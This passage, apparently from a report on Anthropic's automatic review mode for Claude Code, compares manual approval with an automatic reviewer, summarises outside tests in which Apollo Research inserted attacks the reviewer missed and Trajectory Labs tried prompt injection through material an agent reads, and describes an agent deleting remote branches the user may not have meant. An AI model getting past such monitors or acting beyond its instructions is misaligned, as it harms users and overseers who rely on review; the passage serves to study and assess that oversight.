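Testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, so real users may be more careful. The commands were also obviously dangerous, whereas the 52 cases from March involved agents that had plausibly misread their instructions. The comparison doesn't include how many harmless commands automatic review would have blocked, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. Even so, the gap between 13.6 and 89 percent is so large that automatic review very probably catches more obvious dangers than the average person clicking through prompts.

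The comparison from real use is weaker. Among sessions that the company's safety system had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with automatic review. Users chose their own modes, and an AI model graded the harm. The figures also exclude sessions that the safety system did not flag. If automatic review caused more harmless sessions to be flagged, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm would fall even if such harm were just as common.

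Outside firms tested the reviewer against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. After Anthropic used some of the results to strengthen the reviewer, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. Trajectory Labs tested whether hostile instructions in material the agent reads could make it harm the user. With automatic review, none of these attacks succeeded. Without it, only 0.09 percent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the models provided nearly all of the protection in that test.

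None of this measures control. The closest evidence is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. An AI model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged who had made them. On average, people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do and 20 percent of those about how to do it. Together with the high rejection rate for plans, this suggests that people exercise most of their control before the agent starts work.

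The sessions took place before the default changed, so they cannot show whether the change left people with fewer decisions. Counting decisions also gives each one the same weight. Anthropic describes an incident in which a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work in a software project. The agent deleted branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The user had decided what to do, and the harm came from how the agent did it.

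Anyone can still switch from the new default back to manual approval, but people often keep the setting they start with, as many of Collier's participants did with their dial. For them, the company has in effect chosen the level of automation. The default may protect them better than prompts they don't read, while giving them less say over individual actions.

The agent also returns to manual approval by itself if automatic review blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session. Users may then have to take over a task they haven't been following, just when it has gone wrong several times. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.
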